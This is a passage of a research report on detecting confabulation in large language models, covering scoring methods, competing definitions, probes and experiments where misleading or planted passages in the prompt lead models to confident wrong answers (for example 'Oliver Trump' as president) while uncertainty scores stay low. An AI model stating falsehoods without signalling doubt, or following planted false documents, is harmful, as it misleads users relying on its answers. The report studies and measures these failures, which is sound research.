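# Detecting confabulation in large language models: whether models can identify their own unreliable answers, and what context does to the signs

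## What confabulation is, and three ways a model could reveal it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it to predict what comes next in an enormous body of writing, and it learns enough about the world to answer questions on almost any subject in fluent prose. Some of those answers are wrong, and a wrong answer often reads just like a right one, with no "I think" or "I'm not sure" to warn the reader. Researchers call such an answer a confabulation or, more loosely, a hallucination.

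Checking every answer against a reliable source would catch the errors, but it would leave little reason to ask the model. Much research therefore investigates whether errors can be detected with less effort, either from what the model writes or from the numbers it computes while writing.

### How a model produces an answer

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, typically three or four characters long (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, *Nature*). Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" should be a very likely first token. After adding "Charles"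 to the text, the model computes new probabilities, and "Darwin" should be the most likely next token. This process doesn't compare the finished answer with a source. If a user asks the model to check its answer, the model generates the check in the same way.

Each turn of the loop involves a lot of arithmetic. The model converts every token into a list of numbers and then revises that list layer by layer. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), layer $\ell$ makes the revision

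$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list after layer $\ell$, called a hidden state. The model has one for each token at each layer. The MHA term comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and the FFN term comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately.

After the last layer the model turns the final hidden state into one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax then converts the logits $a_i$ into probabilities, and, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes, the next token comes from a draw on those probabilities:

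$$p_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 5, 3 and 1, softmax would give them probabilities of about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The probabilities therefore don't reflect the logits' overall level, which some detectors try to use.

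Sampling means drawing a token at random in proportion to its probability. In the toy vocabulary, the token with probability 0.117 would turn up about once in every nine draws. A setting called temperature divides the logits before softmax. At temperature 0.5, the leading token's probability rises from 0.867 to 0.982, and close to zero the model picks it practically every time. The random seed is the number that starts the random draws, so the same question with a different seed can get a different answer. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1 to see how much the answers varied. They also sampled one at temperature 0.1, which they took as the model's best answer and graded.

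A probability of 0.9 on "Charles" measures how likely the text is to continue with that word, not how likely it is that Charles Darwin wrote the book. The two are related, since most writing about the *Origin* names the right author, but they can differ. The probability also depends on phrasing. A model that could begin its answer with either "Charles" or "It was" will split its probability between them, even if every continuation names Darwin.

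### What the weights hold and what the prompt adds

Training fixes the model's weights, the numbers that govern all this arithmetic, and a prompt doesn't change them. Jurafsky and Martin write that prompting changes "just the context and the activations in the network", where activations are the intermediate results, including hidden states. The sources of an answer can therefore be roughly divided into two. Parametric knowledge is what the model can answer from its weights when given only the question. Context is any other text in the prompt, such as a passage retrieved by a search tool, a hint from the user, or something the model wrote earlier. Both sources feed the same calculation, and the answer isn't labelled with the one it relied on.

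In one example from *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Tianyi Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, "Who is the president of the United States?"

With no context, the model answered "Joe Biden". The researchers then added a false claim to the prompt that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, and the model answered "Oliver Trump is the president of the United States." When they replaced the claim with a neutral hint to think about who won in 2024, the model answered "I don't know."

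The model had the same weights all three times. "Joe Biden" was right when the model was trained but has since gone out of date. "Oliver Trump" is a confabulation, stated in a full sentence. "I don't know" is no more correct than "Oliver Trump", but it does much less harm because it prompts the reader to look elsewhere. It is expressed uncertainty and, because the model gave no answer, also abstention. Oddly, the model gave a name when it had no hint, but gave none after a hint that contained no name. Whether a model expresses doubt evidently depends on the prompt as well as its weights.

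### Where the word comes from, and a narrower use of it

"Confabulation" is a term from psychiatry. The Russian psychiatrist Korsakoff described patients who made false statements from memory, believing they were accurate. He called these statements "pseudo-reminiscences". Bonhoeffer, Wernicke, Pick and Kraepelin later used the term "confabulation", according to *Confabulations (I)* (Lorente-Rovira, Berrios and colleagues, 2011). The patient does not intend to deceive. StatPearls, a medical reference work, repeats the description "honest lying" and gives an example much like the one above, in which a doctor asks who the forty-fourth president of the United States was and the patient gives a wrong name instead of saying "I don't know".

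Confabulating patients and language models behave similarly in that both fill a gap with something fluent and give no warning. Clinicians add that the patient sincerely believes the false memory, but that part of the definition need not apply to a language model.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose "confabulation" as its official term. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines it as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content", and notes that commenters objected to "hallucination" and "fabrication" because they make software sound human. "Confabulation" may have the same problem, since it is also the name of a symptom of brain damage. NIST also applies the term to output that departs from the prompt or contradicts the model's earlier statements. In the rest of this report, a confabulation is a fluent wrong answer given without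 any sign of doubt, which is close to NIST's core definition.

Farquhar and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D, although the instructions are identical. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post from their Oxford research group, OATML, describes the test as asking again with a different seed and seeing whether the answer changes.

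That definition deliberately excludes common misconceptions that a model repeats every time because its training data contained them, systematic failures of reasoning, and falsehoods in pursuit of a reward. Farquhar and colleagues think these have different causes and need different remedies. They may well be right, but a user who receives a wrong answer cannot see its cause, and a detector that works by repeating the question will miss an error that comes back unchanged. If Qwen2.5-7B names Oliver Trump every time the false claim is in the prompt, its answer is a confabulation in the broad sense but not in the *Nature* sense. Usage has since shifted again, and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for confident errors that no rephrasing of the question corrects.

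### Three things "the model can tell" might mean

Suppose someone claims that a model can tell when it is confabulating. There are three quite different experiments that might lie behind the claim.

One way is to show the model its own answer and ask whether the answer is right or how sure the model is of it. The model's reply is the evidence, so this method needs access only to text.

Another experiment uses the model's output probabilities instead of what the model writes about itself. A model might print "1912" with a probability of 0.99 or 0.30, and the user would see the same four digits. Researchers can turn those probabilities into a reliability score, which is any number meant to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. They can also sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they disagree.

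The remaining experiment examines the model's hidden states. Researchers ask the model many questions, grade its answers, save the hidden states, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the grades from the states. If the probe does well on new questions, the hidden states carry information about whether the answer is right. But the probe needs the researchers' grades to learn to detect that information, and its success does not show that the model uses the information when it writes.

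Success in one of these experiments does not guarantee success in the others. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the last hidden state, so whatever those probabilities reveal is in principle also in the state, though a small probe may fail to find it. The state can also contain a great deal that the probabilities leave out, because the final step only has to score possible next tokens. When the model is asked about its answer, its reply is newly generated text with its own prompt and probabilities. A model could write "I'm certain" after every answer even if its wrong answers had much lower probabilities than its right ones.

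P(True), a popular method, combines asking the model with measuring its output probabilities. It shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and uses the probability of the reply "True" as its score. Someone who sees only the reply does not see this probability.

### Scoring a detector

To compare such methods, researchers need a way to grade a reliability score. Take five answers, with a confidence between 0 and 1 for each:

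| Answer | Correct? | Confidence | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| B | right | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| C | wrong | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| D | right | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| E | wrong | 0.3 | 0.09 |

The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Three right answers (A, B and D) and two wrong ones (C and E) make six pairs. A and B both score higher than C and E, while D scores higher than E but lower than C. The right answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

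AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration measures how closely their values match the share of answers that are right. For example, about 80% of the answers with a confidence of about 0.8 should be right. Answers A, B and C have an average confidence of 0.80, but only two of the three (67%) are right, so their confidence is too high. D and E average 0.45 and one of the two is right, so their confidence is slightly too low. These gaps mean nothing with so few answers, and a real test needs enough answers in each band of confidence.

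The Brier score depends on both the order and the size of the confidences. It is the average squared difference between each answer's confidence and its outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Here the squared differences add up to 0.79, which gives a score of 0.158. Answer C, the confident error, accounts for more than half of the total.

A set of confidences can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Dividing all five confidences by ten keeps their order, so the AUROC is still 0.83, but the Brier score rises to 0.51 and the numbers become useless as statements of confidence. If every answer instead gets a confidence of 0.6, calibration is perfect because three in five answers are right. The Brier score is then 0.24, but the AUROC is only 0.5 because identical scores cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. A good AUROC may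 be enough for a system that passes its least reliable answers to a person, but a system that displays "80% sure" to its users also needs calibration.

### The three meanings come apart in practice

Two studies have run all three kinds of detector on the same answers. Farquhar and colleagues averaged their results over 30 combinations of models and question sets. Their main score was semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers to one question vary in meaning. Tianyi Zhou, Medina and Chawla reported results for each model and question set separately. In their rows below, the output-probability score is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and the probe reads the hidden state of the last token generated. All figures are AUROC.

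| Test | Asking, by P(True) | Output probabilities | Probe on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues, average | 0.698 | 0.790 | 0.687 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.537 | 0.591 | 0.794 |
| Fanar1-9b, TriviaQA | 0.672 | 0.774 | 0.739 |
| Gemma3-12B, math | 0.779 | 0.683 | 0.834 |

The contrast is sharpest in the second row, which covers TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Asking Qwen2.5-7B about its answers was barely better than chance, while a probe on the same model ranked a right answer above a wrong one about four times in five. Anyone who had only tried asking would have concluded that the model's errors were almost undetectable. Probes are not always better, though. For Fanar1-9b, an Arabic-centered model, average log-probability did better than the probe on trivia questions, and in Farquhar and colleagues' average the probe came last,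 just behind asking.

The rows are not comparable because the models, the questions and the form of P(True) differ. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, gave the model up to twenty worked examples before asking. They also graded every method on all wrong answers, not only the arbitrary ones that semantic entropy is meant to catch, so its score of 0.790 probably understates how well it catches those. They commented that language models are better at knowing what they don't know than earlier work had argued: "they just don't know they know what they don't know." The spread of the answers contained information about what the model didn't know, and asking the model recovered only part of it.

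That gap may not be permanent, because Farquhar and colleagues noticed that P(True) seemed to improve as models got bigger. The largest model used for the table's figures had 70 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of late 2026.

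## Deciding which wrong answers to count

An AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so it depends on the wrong answers in the test as well as on the detector. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much the choice matters. For each question that a model had got wrong, they drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5 and checked whether all of them meant the same as the original answer. They then built two tests of equal size, one containing only errors that came back unchanged and the other only errors that varied. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on trivia questions:

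| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.923 | 0.522 |
| Answer probability | 0.846 | 0.624 |
| P(True) | 0.802 | 0.684 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.927 | 0.792 |

Semantic entropy relies on differences between repeated answers, so it has almost no signal when the model keeps making the same error. But the other detectors got worse too, including the probe, which doesn't use repeated answers.

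If a test mixes the two kinds of error and the right answers stay the same, the AUROC of semantic entropy is the average of its scores on each kind, weighted by how common each kind is. The same detector would score 0.84 if one in five errors were repeated and 0.60 if four in five were.

The mix of varying and repeated errors also differs between models. Tan and colleagues found that, across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, varying errors on science questions fell sharply with size, while repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. A larger model makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them are repeated errors, which semantic entropy misses.

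### Sorting errors by rephrasing the question

Kim and colleagues sort errors by whether a different wording of the question corrects them. Their labels belong to a question and a particular model, and they assign them as follows:

1. Ask the original question. If the answer is right, leave the question out.
2. Otherwise, ask again with different wordings, instructions and sampling settings, none of which may add a hint.
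3. If any answer is right, the error is a semantic illusion.
4. If no answer is right but at least one expresses doubt, label the question as expressed uncertainty.
5. If every answer is wrong and none expresses doubt, the error is a confabulation.

In symbols, let $c$ range over the original prompt and all its variants, and let $r(c)$ be the model's answer to $c$. For a question that the model first got wrong, the labels are

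$$\begin{aligned}
\text{semantic illusion:}\quad & \exists c:\ \text{correct}(r(c)) = 1\\
\text{expressed uncertainty:}\quad & \forall c:\ \text{correct}(r(c)) = 0\ \text{ and }\ \exists c:\ \text{unc}(r(c)) = 1\\
\text{confabulation:}\quad & \forall c:\ \text{correct}(r(c)) = 0\ \text{ and }\ \text{unc}(r(c)) = 0
\end{aligned}$$

where "unc" is 1 if the answer expresses uncertainty. The name "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know perfectly well that it was Noah's ark.

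An example from Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, shows how the labels work. The question is which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and the right answer is Oasis. Suppose that a model first answers "The Stone Roses" and then gives these (invented) answers to ten paraphrases:

| Paraphrase | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which famous group gave its first concert at the Boardwalk club? | The Stone Roses |
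| Whose first gig took place at the Boardwalk club? | Happy Mondays |
| Name the famous band that made its live debut at the Boardwalk club. | The Stone Roses |
| The Boardwalk club hosted the first gig of which famous band? | Oasis |
| What well-known band first played live at the Boardwalk club? | The Stone Roses |
| At the Boardwalk club, which famous band played its first show? | The Smiths |
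| Which famous band's first ever gig was at the Boardwalk club? | The Stone Roses |
| Who, among famous bands, debuted at the Boardwalk club? | Happy Mondays |
| The first gig of which famous band was at the Boardwalk club? | The Stone Roses |
| Which famous band began performing live at the Boardwalk club? | The Stone Roses |

The single answer "Oasis" makes this a semantic illusion. If that answer had been "I don't know", the label would be expressed uncertainty, and if it had been "The Smiths", the label would be confabulation. A right answer takes precedence over any number of expressions of doubt, so one "Oasis" and nine replies of "I don't know" would still count as a semantic illusion. A paraphrase that mentioned the Gallagher brothers would break the rule against hints.

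When each question was paraphrased thirty times, Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, answered the median semantic illusion correctly on 17% of the paraphrases, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 13%. If each paraphrase had an independent 13% chance of getting a right answer, ten paraphrases would all fail about one time in four, and the question would be mislabeled as a confabulation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat the share of confabulations as an upper limit, because more paraphrases can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse. They still recommend about ten paraphrases, because labels based on ten agreed well with labels based on thirty (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

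Luck can also produce the opposite mistake. A model that guesses right one time in twenty has a 40% chance of at least one right answer in ten tries, and the scheme would then treat the fact as something the model can access. Kim and colleagues did check that their paraphrases weren't giving answers away. For each one they compared the probability of the right answer $A$ given the paraphrase $V$ with its probability given the original question $Q$:

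$$\Delta I = \log P(A \mid V) - \log P(A \mid Q)$$

The differences centered near zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations. That rules out hints as the main explanation, but it doesn't rule out lucky guesses.

### What researchers have been counting

Most research on hallucination doesn't separate these cases. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers on text models from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, all with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Another 40% counted any factual error, however hesitant, 21% counted text that departs from a source document, and 4% counted answers that contradict themselves. They also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. Of these, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

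The distinction affected results when Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on short factual questions from two public sets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They labelled the errors twice, first using three instructions that only asked for an answer, then adding a fourth that invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The miss rates below are averages for the seven detectors that rely on a measure of uncertainty.

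| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, no invitation | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Missed by detectors | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Share of errors, with invitation | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Missed by detectors | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |

One added instruction removed almost all of the confabulations, and the detectors missed an average of 50.4% of those that remained, up from 34.2%. That average is uncertain because results varied widely between the seven methods, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points, about twice the size of the rise. There were also few confabulations left to detect. At 4% of errors, a test with 500 wrong answers would contain about 20.

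The invitation changed how the errors were sorted without making the detectors worse. It moved most of the errors that were easier to detect out of the confabulation category and left the hardest ones there. Under both labellings, the detectors saw only the original question, and they missed about 35% of all errors when each category's miss rate is weighted by its share of the errors.

Before the invitation, the cases that moved counted as confabulations, which means that none of the model's answers to them had expressed doubt, including its answer to the original question, the only one a user would see. Kim and colleagues consider it a failure when a detector gives its highest hallucination scores to questions labelled as expressed uncertainty. This is fair if the answer under test is "I don't know", but it seems too harsh for the cases that moved, because a detector should flag a plainly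 stated wrong answer, whatever the model might have said under another instruction.

These results also suggest a simple test: repeat the question and tell the model it may say "I don't know". For roughly five in six of the original confabulations, the model admitted doubt in at least one of the many trials that gave it this option. However, the labels cover only questions that the model first got wrong, so they don't show how often the same option would make it abandon a right answer. Without that number, nobody can say how good the test would be.

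Separating semantic illusions from confabulations is more clearly useful for correcting errors. Without the invitation, uncertainty-based correction methods fixed 29.5% of semantic illusions on average but only 3.9% of confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about a fifth of the confabulations. A system that classified its errors could rephrase the question for a semantic illusion and search for a source for a confabulation.

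### Two nearly opposite meanings of "confabulation"

Farquhar and colleagues reserve the word for wrong answers that vary, Kim and colleagues for errors that no variation corrects. Three cases show how far the definitions diverge:

| Behavior | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The model sometimes names the right target of sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
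| The model repeats a common misconception under every wording, without doubt | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| The model gives a different wrong answer each time and never the right one | Confabulation | Confabulation |

The definitions agree only in the last row. An example from Farquhar and colleagues probably belongs there. When asked about the function of the protein STARD10, Llama 2 Chat 70B said that it regulates one cell process after another, but the reference answer was that it transfers lipids. Further paraphrases might have produced the right answer, in which case Kim and colleagues would call this a semantic illusion too.

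The disagreement is partly about why a model's answers vary. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the errors they detect to a lack of knowledge. Kim and colleagues would reply that a model that sometimes names the right drug target evidently knows it but applies that knowledge inconsistently. Both can be partly right, since a model might have learned a fact too weakly to produce it reliably.

*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the older meaning, describing confabulations as arbitrary or mutually inconsistent answers. Results under one definition therefore don't carry over to the other. The success of semantic entropy in the *Nature* paper is little evidence that it can detect errors that persist through every rephrasing, and a detector that misses half of those errors may still do well on errors that vary. This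 report's broad definition covers the confident wrong answers in all three rows of the table.

### Ignorance and error despite knowledge

A model can give a wrong answer because it never learned the right one or because it failed to produce one it had learned. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separated these cases by asking each question six times, once with the most likely token at every step and five times at temperature 0.5. They attributed the error to ignorance if none of the six answers was right, concluded that the model knew the answer if all six were right, and excluded questions with one to five right answers.

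They then altered the prompts and repeated the questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, counting any new error as an error despite knowledge. Some of the alterations were mild. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had consistently named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when instructed to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), found that such prompts produced errors on 4% to 14% of the questions that a model had answered correctly all six times. Of these errors, 9% to 43% came with high certainty, as measured by token probabilities or semantic entropy. So a model that can answer a question may still get it wrong and show little uncertainty in its output. Misleading context is a natural way to cause such errors, because it can pull a model away from an answer that it gives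 reliably without that context.

The two kinds of error also respond differently to correction. In the 2024 experiments, adding a sentence that asked for factual answers corrected between 9% and 51% of errors despite knowledge, but never more than 3.2% of errors from ignorance. Part of this gap comes from how the questions were selected, since any change of prompt gives a model another chance at a question it usually gets right. The follow-up experiments added a vector to the model's hidden states to push them toward those of right answers. This corrected between 13% and 21% of errors despite knowledge and between 5% and 7% of errors from ignorance, a smaller gap in the same direction.

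Ignorance in this sense differs from confabulation in Kim and colleagues' sense. A model that fails six times under one wording might succeed under another, so some of the "ignorance" would turn out to be semantic illusion. True ignorance is also more common in some models than in others. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question about it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, both since superseded, had stored between 95% and 98% of the facts. Yet when they answered without reasoning in writing first, they failed to recall between 25% and 33% of the facts.

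The storage test was easier than the recall test. A model had to succeed on only one of two storage tasks, with the original passage to help it. It had to answer all four recall questions correctly, including two that asked about the fact in reverse, so a model that got three right still counted as unable to recall the fact. Even so, missing knowledge can explain few of these failures. This doesn't conflict with the repeated errors that Tan and colleagues found in larger models, because an error can recur with every random seed and still disappear when someone rephrases the question.

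### How an answer gets its label

All of these schemes need someone or something to decide whether an answer is right. Researchers usually use questions with reference answers. The simplest method is to look for the reference answer in the model's output, as both studies of ignorance did. This works for short answers but can reject a correct one that uses different words or gives more detail. A grader must decide, for example, whether to accept "1 October 1998" when the reference is "1998".

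Many researchers now give the question, the reference and the model's answer to another language model, which acts as a judge. Tianyi Zhou, Medina and Chawla used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and told it to return 1 if the answer matched the key information in the reference and 0 if it was wrong, off-topic or misleading. They sampled 15 answers to each question, and if $z_i$ is the judge's verdict on answer $i$, the share of right answers is

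$$r = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{15} z_i$$

They called a question mostly correct if $r$ was above 0.6 (at least ten right answers) and mostly wrong if it was below 0.4 (at most five).

These cut-offs are much looser than requiring six right answers out of six. A question that a model gets right 80% of the time has a 94% chance of reaching ten out of fifteen, and so of being counted among the questions the model can answer. It has only a 26% chance of reaching six out of six, so the study with that requirement would usually discard it.

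A two-way judge also has no separate label for "I don't know", which doesn't match the reference and so presumably gets a 0. Calderon and colleagues used four labels instead: correct, incorrect, partly correct (for answers at a different level of detail), and other, which includes answers that make no attempt. They sampled eight answers per question and computed the share of right answers from the correct and incorrect ones alone:

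$$g = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{incorrect}}$$

Suppose a model gives three right answers, one wrong answer and four replies of "I don't know". Under this rule its score is 3/4, well above the researchers' threshold of 0.5, so the replies can count as evidence that the model can answer the question. If each "I don't know" counts as an error, the score is 3/8, and the question is mostly wrong by Tianyi Zhou, Medina and Chawla's cut-offs. Such replies were rare in Calderon and colleagues' data, where partly correct and other answers together made up less than 5%, but they matter more when the prompt invites the model to admit doubt. For questions with retrieved passages, for example, Tianyi Zhou, Medina and Chawla told the model to say it didn't know if the passages held too little information.

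Faulty labels can make a detector look better than it is, so some researchers check a sample of labels by hand. Simhi and colleagues read forty answers that their string matching had marked as wrong and found one that was essentially right. This suggests that most of the answers marked wrong were wrong, but they did not check the answers marked right.

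## Testing the model with no context, correct context and misleading context

Once answers have labels, a researcher can keep a question fixed, change the text around it, and see what happens to both the answer and the reliability score. Tianyi Zhou, Medina and Chawla did this with two public question sets that come with supporting passages. They took 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, where an answer usually needs facts from two passages, and 1,000 from Natural Questions, where one fact is mostly enough. Fanar1-9b, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B answered them under three conditions:

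- no context, only the question
- correct context, with passages that support the right answer
- misleading context, with a plausible text that supports a wrong answer

Each model answered each question 15 times per condition. Using the cut-offs described above (mostly correct above 0.6, mostly wrong below 0.4), the researchers picked out the questions that changed category. Some went from mostly wrong without context to mostly correct with the right passages, and others from mostly correct without context to mostly wrong with misleading context. The second group is a good test for a detector because the model had the parametric knowledge to answer and still got the questions wrong.

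The main text and the appendix describe the misleading context differently. According to the main text, GPT-4.1 mini rewrote the original supporting passages. But the appendix of the longer version by Tianyi Zhou, Medina and Chawla gives a prompt that supplies only the question and the right answer, with instructions to invent a short text that leads to a wrong but believable answer. An invented text should mislead more often, because a rewritten passage may keep details that still point to the right answer.

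Earlier work on conflicts between context and parametric knowledge suggests that this difference matters. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped the names in passages and found that models tended to keep their original answers. Xie and colleagues (2024) instead wrote coherent, convincing counter-evidence, and models readily followed it. Setiawan (2026), who recounts both results in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, attributes the first to crude substitutions. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) also studied conflicts between a model's prior answer and outside evidence. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compared a one-line false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens making the same claim. The passage raised the probability of the false answer in all 31 models, by a median of 0.19, but it was also longer, so coherence may not be the only cause.

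### What happened to the uncertainty

Tianyi Zhou, Medina and Chawla wanted to know whether a model's output probabilities and logits would reveal when context had misled it. Their president example, in which Qwen2.5-7B switched from "Joe Biden" to "Oliver Trump", shows why they might not. The table gives the two highest of the five logits they list for the first token of each answer. Its last column applies softmax to those five tokens alone.

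| Context | Highest logit | Second highest | Probability of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Joe", 30.62 | "The", 25.87 | 98.4% |
| False claim about Oliver Trump | "Ol", 45.28 | "Oliver", 32.04 | over 99.99% |
| Neutral hint | "I", 23.25 | "Don", 21.00 | 87.0% |

The false claim raised the top logit and widened its lead over the next-highest one. Anyone using either number as a reliability score would have trusted "Oliver Trump" more than "Joe Biden".

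For the full experiment, the researchers used an uncertainty measure that falls as a token's largest logits rise. They scored each answer by averaging its ten lowest uncertainty values, which belong to its most confident tokens. They then plotted the scores before and after each change of category.

Correct context raised the share of right answers toward 100% and lowered uncertainty, most clearly in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma3-12B. Misleading context pushed the share of right answers toward zero, yet uncertainty stayed low or fell. Ideally it would have risen, because the passage contradicted something the model could otherwise answer. The drop in uncertainty was largest in Gemma3-12B and modest in Fanar1-9b, though Fanar's scores also became more tightly bunched.

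The longer version tests OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B on Natural Questions. The model's uncertainty was steadier, changing relatively little when misleading context turned its answers from mostly right to mostly wrong. The researchers suggest that this reflects better calibration, but that seems generous, because a score that changes so little when the answers become wrong doesn't help detect the errors either.

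It's harder to say how much worse a detector would perform, because the results are density curves, with no AUROC for answers given with context. They also leave out questions that a model answered correctly despite the false text. A working detector would have to rank those correct answers above the misled ones, and the experiment doesn't show whether this score can.

### What the models were told to do

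Tianyi Zhou, Medina and Chawla changed the instructions as well as the context between conditions. Without context, they asked the model only for a direct and concise answer. With context, they used a prompt adapted from Microsoft's documentation for retrieval systems. They told the model to "Answer ONLY with the facts listed in the list of sources below", to cite its source, and to say it didn't know if the sources held too little information.

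Under that instruction, the model should answer "Oliver Trump". Its confidence may therefore be about the content of the source, which is clear, while the judge grades the answer against the facts. Low uncertainty would then be appropriate for the model's task but wouldn't help the user tell whether the answer is true.

This weakens the claim that misleading context makes a model overconfident about the world. But the score still fails as a detector, because real retrieval systems use prompts like this one and their users need to know when an answer is wrong.

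An experiment by Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, shows how much the instruction can matter. He gave five models 100 questions, each with a document containing a false answer. When the prompt said to use only the document, the models followed it practically every time. When it said to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, they followed the same document much less:

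| Model | Followed the false document when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.8% |

So a model that follows a document may still be able to give another answer. But models also follow false text without being told to use "only the document". In a larger test with 450 questions, Jeripity Venkata put the false sentence before the question, and Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed it at least 97% of the time. In many of those cases the model didn't know the correct answer anyway, since the five models could answer only 40% to 62% of the questions unaided.

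Jeripity Venkata recorded answers but not confidence. The uncertainty measurements still need to be repeated with both instructions. If uncertainty rose when the model was asked what is true, the low values in the original experiment would be due in large part to the prompt.

The prompts may also have affected the uncertainty score by changing the length of the answers. For example, a bare name might have four tokens, all of which are averaged, while a sentence with a citation might have twenty, of which only the ten most confident are averaged. The longer answer could therefore get a lower uncertainty score even if the model were equally uncertain about the name.

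Some of the answers marked "wrong" may also have been "I don't know", since the judge had no separate label for that reply. This stock phrase can have very predictable tokens, so it could get a low uncertainty score even though it expresses doubt and is not a confabulation.

Setiawan's experiment suggests how common this might be. He tested three small models, including Qwen2.5-7B, on questions from the same two sets, and told them to answer only from the passages supplied and to abstain if those didn't contain enough information. With five passages that didn't contain the answer, the models answered at most 1% of questions. When he replaced one of the five with a passage edited to support a wrong answer, they answered 41.6% on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error, while only 3% were right.

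An instruction to abstain thus works well when the answer is missing but much less well when a false answer is present. Asking the models to reason about the passages before deciding only lowered the 41.6% to 37.8%. Setiawan explains that such prompts make a model check whether the passages contain enough information, and a false passage passes that check.

The average combines very different rates for the question sets. With the same abstention prompt and an edited passage, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71.3% of Natural Questions items but only 19.4% of HotpotQA items. If it behaved similarly in Tianyi Zhou, Medina and Chawla's tests, many of its HotpotQA "errors" would have been abstentions. But the share could be much smaller. Setiawan suspects that swapping a name often breaks the link between the two passages that a HotpotQA question needs, whereas a short text written to mislead can state the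 wrong answer directly. This problem is less likely to affect the Natural Questions results.

### True passages about something else

A true passage can still be misleading. For example, a search tool might return last year's figure, or the population of another town with the same name. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared such passages with false ones that support the same wrong answer. Its prompt gave no instruction on how to use the context, which removes the main difficulty with the previous experiment.

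Each of the 959 questions has five options, one of which is "Insufficient information". For example, one question is about the minimum wage in Nebraska on January 1, 1997, and the right answer is \$4.25.

| Context | What it says | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The rate on January 1, 1997 was \$4.25 | None |
| False | The rate on January 1, 1997 was \$5.15 | Wrong value for the right date |
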